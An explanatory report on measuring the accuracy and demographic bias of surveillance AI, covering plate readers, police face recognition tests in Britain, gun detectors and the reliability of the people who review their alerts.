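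The share of alerts worth acting on may have been lower than 29%. A "correct match" seems to mean that the plate was on the list, which doesn't guarantee that the police were still looking for the car. In Los Angeles, an audit found that police had improperly "investigated" 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged their cars, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. TechSpot reports that outdated or inaccurate data from other jurisdictions was a primary cause. An audit should count misreads and outdated entries separately, since better cameras fix only the misreads.

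Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* contrasts Roseville's 29% with Flock's claims of 93% to 99% accuracy. These figures could both be right if the first measures correct alerts and the second measures correct plate reads. In an invented example, cameras read a million plates and get 99% right, leaving 10,000 misreads. If one in 2,000 of those misreads happens to match a listed plate, there are five false alerts. If the cameras also correctly read the plates of two wanted cars, two of the seven alerts are correct, a precision of 29%.

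Flock didn't dispute the errors but called Roseville's installation unusual. The city had asked for cameras that were higher, farther from the traffic and facing the rear of vehicles, and it was using older hardware. It chose rear views to avoid recording drivers' faces, which is a reasonable goal. If that choice made the cameras much less accurate, the city would have found out by checking alerts for the first few weeks, and could have weighed the errors against the gain in privacy.

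Roseville says no misread led to a stop or an arrest, because officers must confirm the plate before acting. Flock supplies about 6,000 communities. If others published their counts of alerts and misreads, anyone could check Flock's claim that Roseville is an exception.

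## Measuring whether errors fall unequally on demographic groups

A system can pass a test on the buyer's own cameras and still make far more mistakes about one group than about others. Suppose 5% of the people who pass a camera are Black, and the software raises false alerts about them ten times as often as about everyone else. The overall false alert rate is then only 45% higher than if the lower rate applied to everyone, so a buyer who looks only at the average could easily overlook the disparity.

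To check a "no bias" claim, such as Facewatch's or IntelliVision's promise of "zero bias", a tester has to measure each type of error separately for each demographic group. Specialists call a difference in an error rate between groups a demographic differential. Software can have a large differential for false matches and a small one for misses, or the reverse.

### Who each error harms

A false match in live face recognition harms the passer-by whom officers stop, while one in a retrospective search harms someone in the database, because the software returns that person's picture instead of the real suspect's. British police arrested a man named Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of south Asian heritage. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports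 that his picture was on file only because he had been wrongly arrested in 2021 after being attacked on a night out.

A miss usually benefits the wanted person and harms the people an arrest would have protected, but unequal miss rates can still be unfair to people on the watchlist. If the software misses wanted white men more often than wanted Black men, a Black man is more likely to be caught than a white man wanted for the same offence.

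For gun detection, a miss endangers everyone in the building. A false alert mainly endangers the person holding the phone or crisp packet.

### What NIST found

The best-known measurements come from NIST's 2019 study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*. NIST ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than eight million people. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and for some algorithms by a factor of more than 100. Miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three.

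On good-quality photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had higher rates than men, and children and old people had higher rates than other adults. Several algorithms developed in China did not have high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests the training images were part of the cause.

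Some of the one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between demographic groups. Facewatch bases its claim on this finding, which applies only to particular algorithms submitted in 2019.

NIST now includes demographic results in its continuing evaluation. For one-to-one algorithms, it publishes false match rates by sex, age and region of birth, and compares the worst-affected group with the average. A buyer can therefore look up results for a recent version of a vendor's algorithm instead of accepting a 2019 result for an older one.

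### The software on Britain's police database

British police search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, comparing pictures of unknown people with some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the database's face recognition software, made by Cognitec. The NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reported the results that December.

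NPL used photographs of the same 401 volunteers as in its Corsight test. They were actors, extras and police cadets aged 12 to 76, and included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people, with fairly similar numbers of men and women in each group. Only 24 volunteers were of mixed or other ethnicity, and the study gives no separate results for them. The photographs were collected in 2022 for an earlier test of NEC's software, which the National Physical Laboratory (2023) carried out for the Metropolitan Police.

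Each volunteer had custody-style photographs, smartphone pictures taken by testers and pictures from an ordinary digital camera, and all but one had selfies. Lighting and backgrounds varied except in the custody-style photographs, but the faces were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, which is better than much CCTV footage.

As in the Corsight test, the testers searched about 180,000 custody photographs with and without the volunteers' own pictures among them. The database held roughly 30,000 photographs for each sex in each of the three main ethnic groups. The testers ran 3,513 searches with the person's picture included and 3,914 without it. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of those 3,914 searches that still returned a match.

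With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns candidates when the right person isn't in the database, so the results at different thresholds matter more.

| Threshold | True matches found | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
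| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, nearly one search in ten for a Black woman returned a false match, compared with one in 250 for a Black man. Black women were 15% of the volunteers but, by these figures, accounted for roughly half of the false matches. A combined rate for Black people would have hidden most of the difference between women and men. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

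The exact ratio of the Black to the white false match rate is much less certain than the existence of a gap. Dividing 5.5% by 0.04% gives about 138, but the standard error of the white rate, a measure of its uncertainty, was also 0.04%. The standard error would equal the rate if only one of the 168 white volunteers was ever falsely matched, and in that case a second could have halved the ratio.

The ratio also depends on the threshold. It falls to about ten at 0.75 and four at 0.70, while the gap grows from 5 to 21 to 39 percentage points. A vendor could use the falling ratio to argue that a looser threshold is fairer, even though it produces many more false matches for Black people, so a test report should give the false match rate for each group.

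The software's misses followed a different pattern from its false matches. At the strictest threshold, 0.90, it missed 2% of Asian people, 9% of white people and 13% of Black people. Black men, who had few false matches at lower thresholds, had the highest miss rate, at 17%. The software made no false matches at 0.90, so a vendor reporting only false matches could have called it unbiased.

### From the test to real searches

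Police do not search for equal numbers of people from each group, so NPL also calculated what would happen if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false top candidates. Asian men would be 7% of the people searched for and 27% of the false top candidates, while white men would be 69% and 29%.

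That calculation uses the test's balanced database. The real database is about 100 times larger and, judging by arrests, holds many more pictures of white men than of Black women. False candidates usually belong to the same group as the person searched for, so the extra pictures would probably raise the false match rate most for white men. The ratios between groups could therefore be smaller in police use than in the test, even though false matches would be more common overall.

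The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances" and that the software finds over 99% of true matches at the police's own setting. In the NPL results, the software found only 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, so the police were probably using about 0.80 or lower. The test found large demographic differences at those thresholds.

### The threshold that police changed back

The Home Office received the first results in March 2024, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister Jones (*Police*, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, responded by ordering a stricter threshold, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

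The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to its documents, the stricter threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number returning possible matches would drop from about 14,000 to 3,500.

According to the documents, the change significantly reduced bias but also significantly harmed "operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

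The strength of the police's argument depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match and lost only about one true match in 14. If real searches behaved similarly, most of the lost leads were wrong. But CCTV and doorbell images are often poor, which lowers the scores of true matches, so the police may also have lost many correct leads. They could have found out by investigating a random sample of the leads the higher threshold removed.

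The public learned of the bias only in December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of Britain's data protection regulator said her office had heard about it the week before, and called this disappointing. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that retrospective searches were still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

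### What "no statistically significant bias" means

The Home Office responded by buying new software from Idemia. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the software "has no statistically significant bias". The evidence for this is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers and almost the same database.

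The new software did much better. Every true match scored 3,981 or more, and no false match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between these scores produced no errors for any group. Outside that range, differences reappeared. At a strict threshold of 7,727, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a statistically significant difference. At a loose threshold of 2,010, the FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women.

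NPL did not find the last of these differences statistically significant. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the groups' true rates are equal. When NPL compared all six combinations of ethnicity and sex together, that probability was 6.8%.

A direct comparison of Black and white women, however, shows a gap of 5.9 percentage points. NPL's standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 11 points, which would count as statistically significant. The six groups form 15 possible pairs, and picking one after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely. But the Cognitec test had already given a good reason to look specifically at Black women.

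The perfect results also depend on a gap between the scores of true and false matches, which NPL found after running the test and which may not exist elsewhere. A database 100 times larger would probably contain some closer lookalikes, and blurred pictures would lower the scores of true matches.

Even at a fixed threshold, if 1,000 independent searches produce no false matches, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false match rate is still about 0.3%, by the 3/n rule. That is more than seven times the 0.04% rate that Cognitec's software had for white people. A test with 1,000 searches per group could therefore find no false matches for either of two groups, even if one group's true rate is 0.04% and the other's is 0.3%.

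The Idemia test included about 590 searches for 60 Black women. These searches were not independent, because a woman who resembles someone in the database may be falsely matched in several of her photographs. NPL's standard errors at the loose threshold suggest that the 590 searches provide only about as much information as 160 independent ones. The absence of false matches is therefore compatible with an actual false-match rate of up to about 2% for Black women under test conditions.

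Under NPL's rules, a system counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. NPL recruited 401 people because a smaller sample would have been less likely to reveal differences. A vendor that applied the same rule to a test with 20 volunteers would almost certainly pass, and could then claim "no statistically significant bias" even though the test was too small to find any.

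### What sample would settle it

To show that a group's false match rate is below 0.04%, a tester needs about 7,500 independent searches without a false match. Comparing two groups can take many more. For true rates of p₁ and p₂, the number of independent searches needed in each group is roughly

> n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives the test an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level. The next table uses an assumed rate of 0.04% for one group.

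| Other group's true rate | Ratio | Independent searches per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 138 | 140 |
| 0.4% | 10 | 2,700 |
| 0.12% | 3 | 20,000 |
| 0.08% | 2 | 59,000 |

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) could detect the difference in Cognitec's error rates between demographic groups with only 111 Black volunteers because the difference was so large. A sample of that size would not be enough to reliably detect a threefold difference at such low error rates.

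Testers can measure false matches without recruiting 20,000 volunteers per group, which would be extremely expensive. They can take one existing photograph of each of thousands of people, remove all other pictures of those people from the database, and run the searches. NIST's tests are so large because they use photographs that government agencies already hold. A police force could do something similar with custody photographs, provided it has a lawful basis and its records correctly identify the people pictured.

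A better rule would set the largest acceptable difference in advance. For example, no group's false match rate could be more than 0.1 percentage points above another's. The software would pass only if the whole confidence interval for each difference was within that limit. Vendors would then have a reason to run large tests, because a small test gives a wide interval and the software would fail.

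### Two tests of the same cameras

Essex Police paused live face recognition after commissioning two studies of its Corsight software. Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised about half of the people on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others.

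In the second study, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested Corsight's software on recorded video. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%), but the differences were not statistically significant. Both studies found the software better at recognising Black people than white people, so they do not contradict each other, and together they are stronger evidence of a real difference than either is alone.

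Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, said that an offender passing the cameras in Essex was more likely to be identified if he was Black. A force that catches wanted Black people more reliably than wanted white people is enforcing the law unequally, even though everyone correctly identified was on the list for a reason.

This is also the opposite of the pattern for Cognitec, which missed Black men most often at a strict threshold. A buyer has to test a product to know which group it makes more errors on.

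False alerts were rare in both studies. Essex Police writes in its guide to the results, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. But in the Cambridge report, four of the six misidentified people were Black, compared with only a quarter of the participants, which the report called "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

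NPL's results depended on the threshold. At a threshold of 55, with a watchlist of 180,000, the seven false alerts came from three volunteers, two Black and one Asian. Even if every volunteer were equally likely to trigger a false alert, a group of three would include no white person about one time in five. At 50, there were enough false alerts for the difference between groups to be statistically significant, and NPL judged the software not equitable at that threshold with a watchlist of 18,000.

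Test conditions affected recognition at least as much as demographics did. The software recognised 93% of passes on one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84% on another at Oxford Street. A tester therefore has to send people from every group past the same cameras in the same light, or the effects of location may be mistaken for demographic differences.

Essex now uses a threshold of 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. Corsight has since announced 353,000 scans without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is good evidence that the overall false match rate is low, with an upper limit of about one in 118,000. But if 5% of those scans were of Black people, the upper limit for them would be about one in 5,900, so the rate could still differ greatly between groups.

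### Detectors that do not recognise faces

Most of the products described so far detect people or objects and never compare faces, but they can still work better for some groups than for others. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) labelled pedestrians in a large collection of driving footage as having lighter or darker skin. Standard detectors were worse at finding the people with darker skin, and neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the gap.

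Age seems to matter more. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 leading detectors it examined missed children more often than adults, but found no significant difference between men and women. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, by Li, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, later found that eight newer detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults.

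These studies used detectors and images meant for self-driving cars, whereas a security camera usually looks down from a wall or ceiling. The exact figures won't transfer, but the higher error rate for children could. A railway that buys intrusion detection to keep teenagers off the tracks should include short people in its staged events.

The same weakness could affect gun detection. Omnilert's software has to find a human body before it searches for a firearm, so if it misses a small student, it may never search for the gun in the student's hand.

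Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured whether commercial gun detectors perform differently across demographic groups, and Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of their accuracy at all. A Maryland inspector general found no bias in the handling of the crisp-packet alert near Baltimore, but a single alert can't show whether the software's false alert rate differs between groups.

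A school district could measure whether errors fall unequally during its site test. Actors with lighter and darker skin would each carry the same replica gun, phone, umbrella and crisp packet along the same routes, in the same clothes and light. The testers would then compare the rates of missed guns and false alarms between groups. If the software detects 95% of guns carried by one group and 90% of those carried by another, the district would need about 430 independent gun trials per group for an 80% chance of finding the difference. Using the same routes and objects for both groups reduces that number somewhat, because differences between cameras then don't affect the comparison.

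### Why leaving out race does not prevent bias

Surveillance software that never receives anyone's race still learns from pictures that show skin, hair and clothing. Vendors sometimes cite the absence of racial data when asked about bias, but this only rules out a rule that treats people differently because of a racial label.

Face recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar two sets are. If the training photographs include few Black women, the software has fewer examples from which to learn to tell them apart, and it may score two different Black women as more similar than two different white men. Because the software applies the same match threshold to everyone, those higher scores can produce more false matches among Black women.

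A small difference in average scores between groups can produce a large difference in false match rates. Suppose that when the software compares two different people, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an average of 0.4 for one group and 0.5 for another. A threshold of 0.8 is four standard deviations above the first average but only three above the second. The false match rates per comparison are then 0.003% and 0.13%, a ratio of more than 40. If the threshold drops to 0.7, both rates rise and the ratio falls to about 17. With Cognitec's software, the ratio between Black and white people also shrank as the threshold fell.

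Object detectors can also fail because of camera exposure or gaps in training data. A camera that sets its exposure for a bright doorway may render a dark-skinned hand and the dark phone in it as one shape, which the software could mistake for a gun or ignore. A detector trained on few images of headscarves or wheelchairs may fail to detect the people who wear or use them. These errors can occur even if the software does not identify anyone's demographic group.

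Testers need demographic labels for the people in the test to calculate each group's error rate. A vendor can collect these labels from consenting volunteers and use them only for testing, without giving them to the product.

### Unequal exposure

Software with the same error rates for every group can still harm one group more if it is used on that group more often. In South Wales, police officers can photograph someone with a smartphone and search for the face. *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that 24% of the people officers selected in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the area's population.

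People from ethnic minorities were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned. If the software's error rates were equal for both groups, their risk of a false match would also be about four times as high. If it made false matches twice as often for people from ethnic minorities, their risk would be about eight times as high. Replacing the algorithm could remove the difference in error rates, but their risk would still be about four times as high because they were scanned more often.

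The population may not be the right comparison, because officers mostly scan people they suspect of crimes, but people from ethnic minorities were 11% of those arrested in the area, still less than half their share of the scans. The force said the figures raised concerns about disproportionality and that it was reviewing its approach. Only 271 people were scanned that year, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

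Camera placement can also make errors fall unequally on demographic groups. If a chain of shops installs face recognition only in branches with mostly Black customers, most of the people wrongly flagged will be Black, even if the software has the same error rate for every group. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters between 2012 and 2020, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. That disparity alone doesn't show how much was due to the software and how much to the choice of shops.

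The same caution applies to the nine wrongful arrests in the United States that the federation cites, most of which involved Black people. They are strong evidence of unequal harm, but the cause could be the algorithm, the choice of whom to search for, the pictures in the database or what officers did with the match.

The make-up of a watchlist affects both exposure and error rates. If the list consists mostly of young Black men, young Black men who walk past the camera have more lookalikes on it than anyone else does. NPL's balanced database was a fair way to compare algorithms, but a force should repeat the test using a list with the same demographic make-up as its own. Essex Police would first have to collect demographic data on its watchlists, which it doesn't routinely do.

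## Testing the people who review the alerts

Vendors and police forces often respond to worries about false alerts and bias by saying that a person checks each alert before anyone acts on it. The school district with 9,500 cameras shows how much that check can achieve. Its software would raise about 4.5 correct alerts and 3,470 false ones a year, a precision of about 0.13%. Suppose the reviewers pass on 95% of the correct alerts and 2% of the false ones. The schools then receive about 4.3 correct alerts and 69 false ones:

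> precision after review = 4.3 / (4.3 + 69) ≈ 6%

An alert that reaches a school is now about 45 times as likely to be correct, but the schools still get a false alert more than once a week. For half of the alerts they get to be correct, the reviewers could let through no more than about one in every 800 false alerts.

Two reviewers probably won't make their mistakes independently, because a blurred phone that looks like a gun to one person tends to look like a gun to the next. Adding a second reviewer with the same two rates would raise precision to about 75% if their mistakes were independent, but to only about 13% if the second reviewer accepts as real 40% of the false alerts that the first accepted.

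The 95% and 2% figures are invented, and a buyer needs real ones. Much of the research on how people check a machine's decisions uses pairs of faces. It shows which mistakes to test for, though its numbers won't transfer exactly to gun alerts.

### Accepting the machine's suggestion

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Some booklets had no labels. The others had a label beside each pair, "same person" or "different people", and instructions that attributed the labels to a computer or to another human. The labels were right only half the time. The results leave out 33 volunteers who got easy pairs of celebrities wrong.

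| Label | Said "same" when it was one person (H) | Said "same" when it was two people (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one answer:

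> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means someone is better at telling matches from mismatches. A lower c means they need less resemblance before they say "same", much like software with a lower threshold.

The labels had no clear effect on how well volunteers could tell faces apart (d′), but they changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces a match (c). Those who saw "same person" accepted weaker resemblances. They don't seem to have looked any less carefully, so urging reviewers to concentrate may do little good.

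Labels attributed to a human had almost the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, so a second reviewer who can see the first one's decision is likely to lean towards it. This is another reason to doubt that two reviewers make independent mistakes.

The effect was moderate, and most volunteers still rejected most of the wrong "same person" labels, but they had no time limit. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people rely more on the algorithm when they have to hurry. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found the same when masks hid part of the face, in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), participants did worse on wrongly labelled pairs even though they had been told to ignore the labels.

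Labels that are right half the time don't represent modern software well. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, based their simulated system on the output of a real algorithm. In each of five experiments, participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84, some of them with the system's decision on screen. When the system was more than 90% accurate, people were more accurate with it than without it, but on average they were never as accurate as the system alone.

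In the last experiment, the system got eight of the 84 pairs wrong. For one group of participants, the researchers chose pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly unaided, so the errors should have been easy to catch. Participants still often accepted the errors, and overruled many of the system's correct decisions.

A person who looks at the same two pictures as the software can therefore make the final decision less accurate. Reviewers can still be useful because they can obtain evidence that the software never had. An officer can ask a man for his name and identity card, and a guard can walk to the lobby and see what a student is holding. A claim of human review means much more if the reviewer has new evidence than if they only look at the same image again.

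Retrospective searches are harder to review, because the software may return a list of similar faces and leave the reviewer to pick one. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested this with real passport photographs, using software to find the eight most similar faces to each one in a database of millions. Participants picked the right person from only 45% of the lists that included that person, and correctly answered "none of these" for only 45% of the lists that did not. Trained passport officers, who checked an average of 60 such lists a day at work, did no better than students.

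### Missing what is rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. The same thing happens when people compare faces. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants looked for pairs that showed two different people. Participants missed about 25% of these mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the effect in professionals too.

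In the school district, only about one alert in 770 is real, far fewer than one in ten. If the reviewers there dismissed half the real alerts, a service whose software detects 90% of visible guns would report only 45% of them to the schools. The software would still score 90% in the site test.

When software is very precise, false alerts are rare. About one in 208 of the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition alerts in 2024–25 was wrong, so an officer could work through dozens of deployments without seeing a false one. People who review gun alerts are more likely to dismiss a real gun, while officers who review face matches are more likely to accept the wrong person. A buyer should design the test around the mistake that its software's precision makes more likely.

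Mueller and colleagues studied rarity and over-reliance together. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, including 16 mismatches, and told them to expect about 10% mismatches. Participants judged each pair unaided and then again with the output of a real face recognition system. They knew the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar pairs, and it made no mistakes on these. No participant scored 100%, although anyone who copied the system's answers would have.

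One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount overall. But the group that saw only the verdict became more inclined to say "match", missed more of the mismatches and was overconfident about the pairs for which the system's result was least certain. The researchers recommend showing reviewers the score.

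### Ignoring a system that is usually wrong

People can also learn to dismiss a system's alerts without really looking at them. Carragher and Hancock call this disuse, a term from earlier automation research, and note that people rely less on an inaccurate aid. Axelsson warns of the same behaviour in operators who stop trusting their alarms.

It is hard to tell from ordinary records when a reviewer has stopped checking alerts. If 99% of alerts are false, a reviewer who cancels every one without opening it will be right 99% of the time, and will look faster and more decisive than a colleague who watches each clip. The difference appears only when someone brings a gun into the building or a tester simulates it.

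It also needs a different remedy from the rare-target effect. A reviewer who watches the whole clip and still misses the gun may need a larger picture or a longer clip, but one who cancels after half a second needs fewer false alerts. To reduce them, the buyer may have to raise the software's threshold or switch off a badly placed camera.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student at Kenwood High School near Baltimore was sitting on a bench with his teammates, holding a bag of crisps. The people reviewing the alerts made the right decision, but armed police still came. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

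| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's software sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police department's staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

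Under the district's procedure, only trained safety staff decide whether an alert is real. Principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness" and are supposed to contact the safety office if they are worried. The principal contacted the school's police officer 11 minutes after the safety staff had dismissed the alert.

By the time the patrol officers set out, the alert had become a report of a person with a weapon. Officers could not tell from that wording that the report began with software, or that three people had already looked at the picture and rejected it. Officers who knew both facts might have approached differently.

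School officials said Omnilert was working as intended. They had a point, since the company designs its software to flag doubtful objects for people to judge, and the reviewers judged correctly within two minutes. A test that scored only the reviewers' decisions would have counted that evening as a success.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints, and The Banner reported its findings. The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then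 cleared the school grounds.

Staff told the investigators that principals and other administrators had been trained in person before the system went live. The district had no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not verify this. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the system and had trained no one individually. The district says it retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

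The district had received thousands of alerts since buying the system in 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. This percentage isn't exactly the system's precision, because a correct alert, such as one for a police officer's drawn pistol, may not require a call. But a principal who received every alert would have seen at least 99 that needed no police response for each one that did. This principal still took the alert seriously, so a habit of ignoring alerts can't explain what went wrong.

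An Omnilert spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image caused the alert. The inspector general instead attributed it to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. A tester should therefore include false alerts caused by innocent hand positions as well as by innocent objects.

The inspector general also found that Omnilert "did not show any bias". According to The Banner, the inspector general reached this conclusion because the software focuses on a moving object and does not consider race or gender. The Banner mentions no comparison of error rates between groups, so the finding is weak evidence that false alerts affect Black and white students equally.

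The student is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have called the police about a group of white students. Examining the software could not answer his question, which is about a person's judgement. A tester could show reviewers matched clips of Black and white actors holding the same objects in the same way, and compare how often the reviewers confirm a gun for each group. If reviewers wrongly confirm 2% of the false alerts for one group and 4% for the other, the test would need about 1,100 independent judgements per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One district would struggle to collect that many, but a vendor that reviews alerts for hundreds of customers could.

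The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. Reducing the number of recipients is probably the most useful of these changes. A district with 3,470 alerts a year and 15 recipients sends about 52,000 notifications. If recipients wrongly called the police after one in 10,000 notifications, officers would respond to about five cancelled alerts a year, compared with about one if the district had three recipients.

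### Police checks on face matches

The British government has also relied on human review to answer a finding of bias. After the National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's software, the Home Office wrote in its summary that the police were confident that training and established practices protected the public from the bias. The Home Office also asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to inspect how forces use the searches, which was a sensible way to check whether that confidence was justified.

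A retrospective match is supposed to get two checks. According to POST, an operator verifies it and passes it to the investigating officers, who should then look for other evidence. The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence". Bot Mutiny reported that some did not make enough further enquiries before acting, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the result and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found searches that used blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Blurred pictures make comparison harder for both the operator and the software.

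"A small number of cases" could mean very different error rates. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. Somebody therefore had to check possible matches from about 216,000 searches. If officers acted too hastily on one in 1,000 of these, more than 200 investigations a year would go wrong. CaraComp also says that police do not always log their use of the searches. If so, nobody can calculate the real rate from the records.

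The number of matches to check may keep growing. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the same inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to run one before closing any investigation with a usable image. Forces that follow this advice need enough people who can carry out the second check properly.

Officers have better evidence with live alerts because the person is in front of them. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* says that an officer decides what to do after an alert and must have reasonable grounds for any arrest. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched officers make these decisions during the Metropolitan Police's early trials, for a 2019 University of Essex report. Officers judged 26 of 42 alerts credible enough to act on. They managed to stop 22 people, and 14 of those were not the person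 on the watchlist.

The officers therefore screened out 16 alerts, but most of the people they did stop had been misidentified. The software has improved greatly since then, but the officers' performance is harder to judge. In 2024–25 the software wrongly flagged ten people and officers stopped six of them, so they rejected at most 40% of the false alerts by looking, compared with 98% in the school-district example. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The six stops were short, which suggests that officers corrected the mistake quickly once they could ask questions.

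### Testing reviewers with known alerts

A tester can measure both kinds of reviewer error by mixing alerts with known answers into the ordinary queue. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. A recording of an actor with a replica gun shows whether they pass on real alerts, and a recording of a phone, an umbrella or a crisp packet shows whether they reject false ones. The recordings have to look live, because reviewers would recognize a test if a clip showed an empty corridor in summer light at noon on a school day in January.

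When a reviewer confirms a test alert, the system must stop it before it reaches the police or the school, and someone outside the review room should be ready to step in if it doesn't. Reviewers also need a rule that they treat every alert as real. Otherwise the tests could lead a reviewer to dismiss a real gunman as another exercise.

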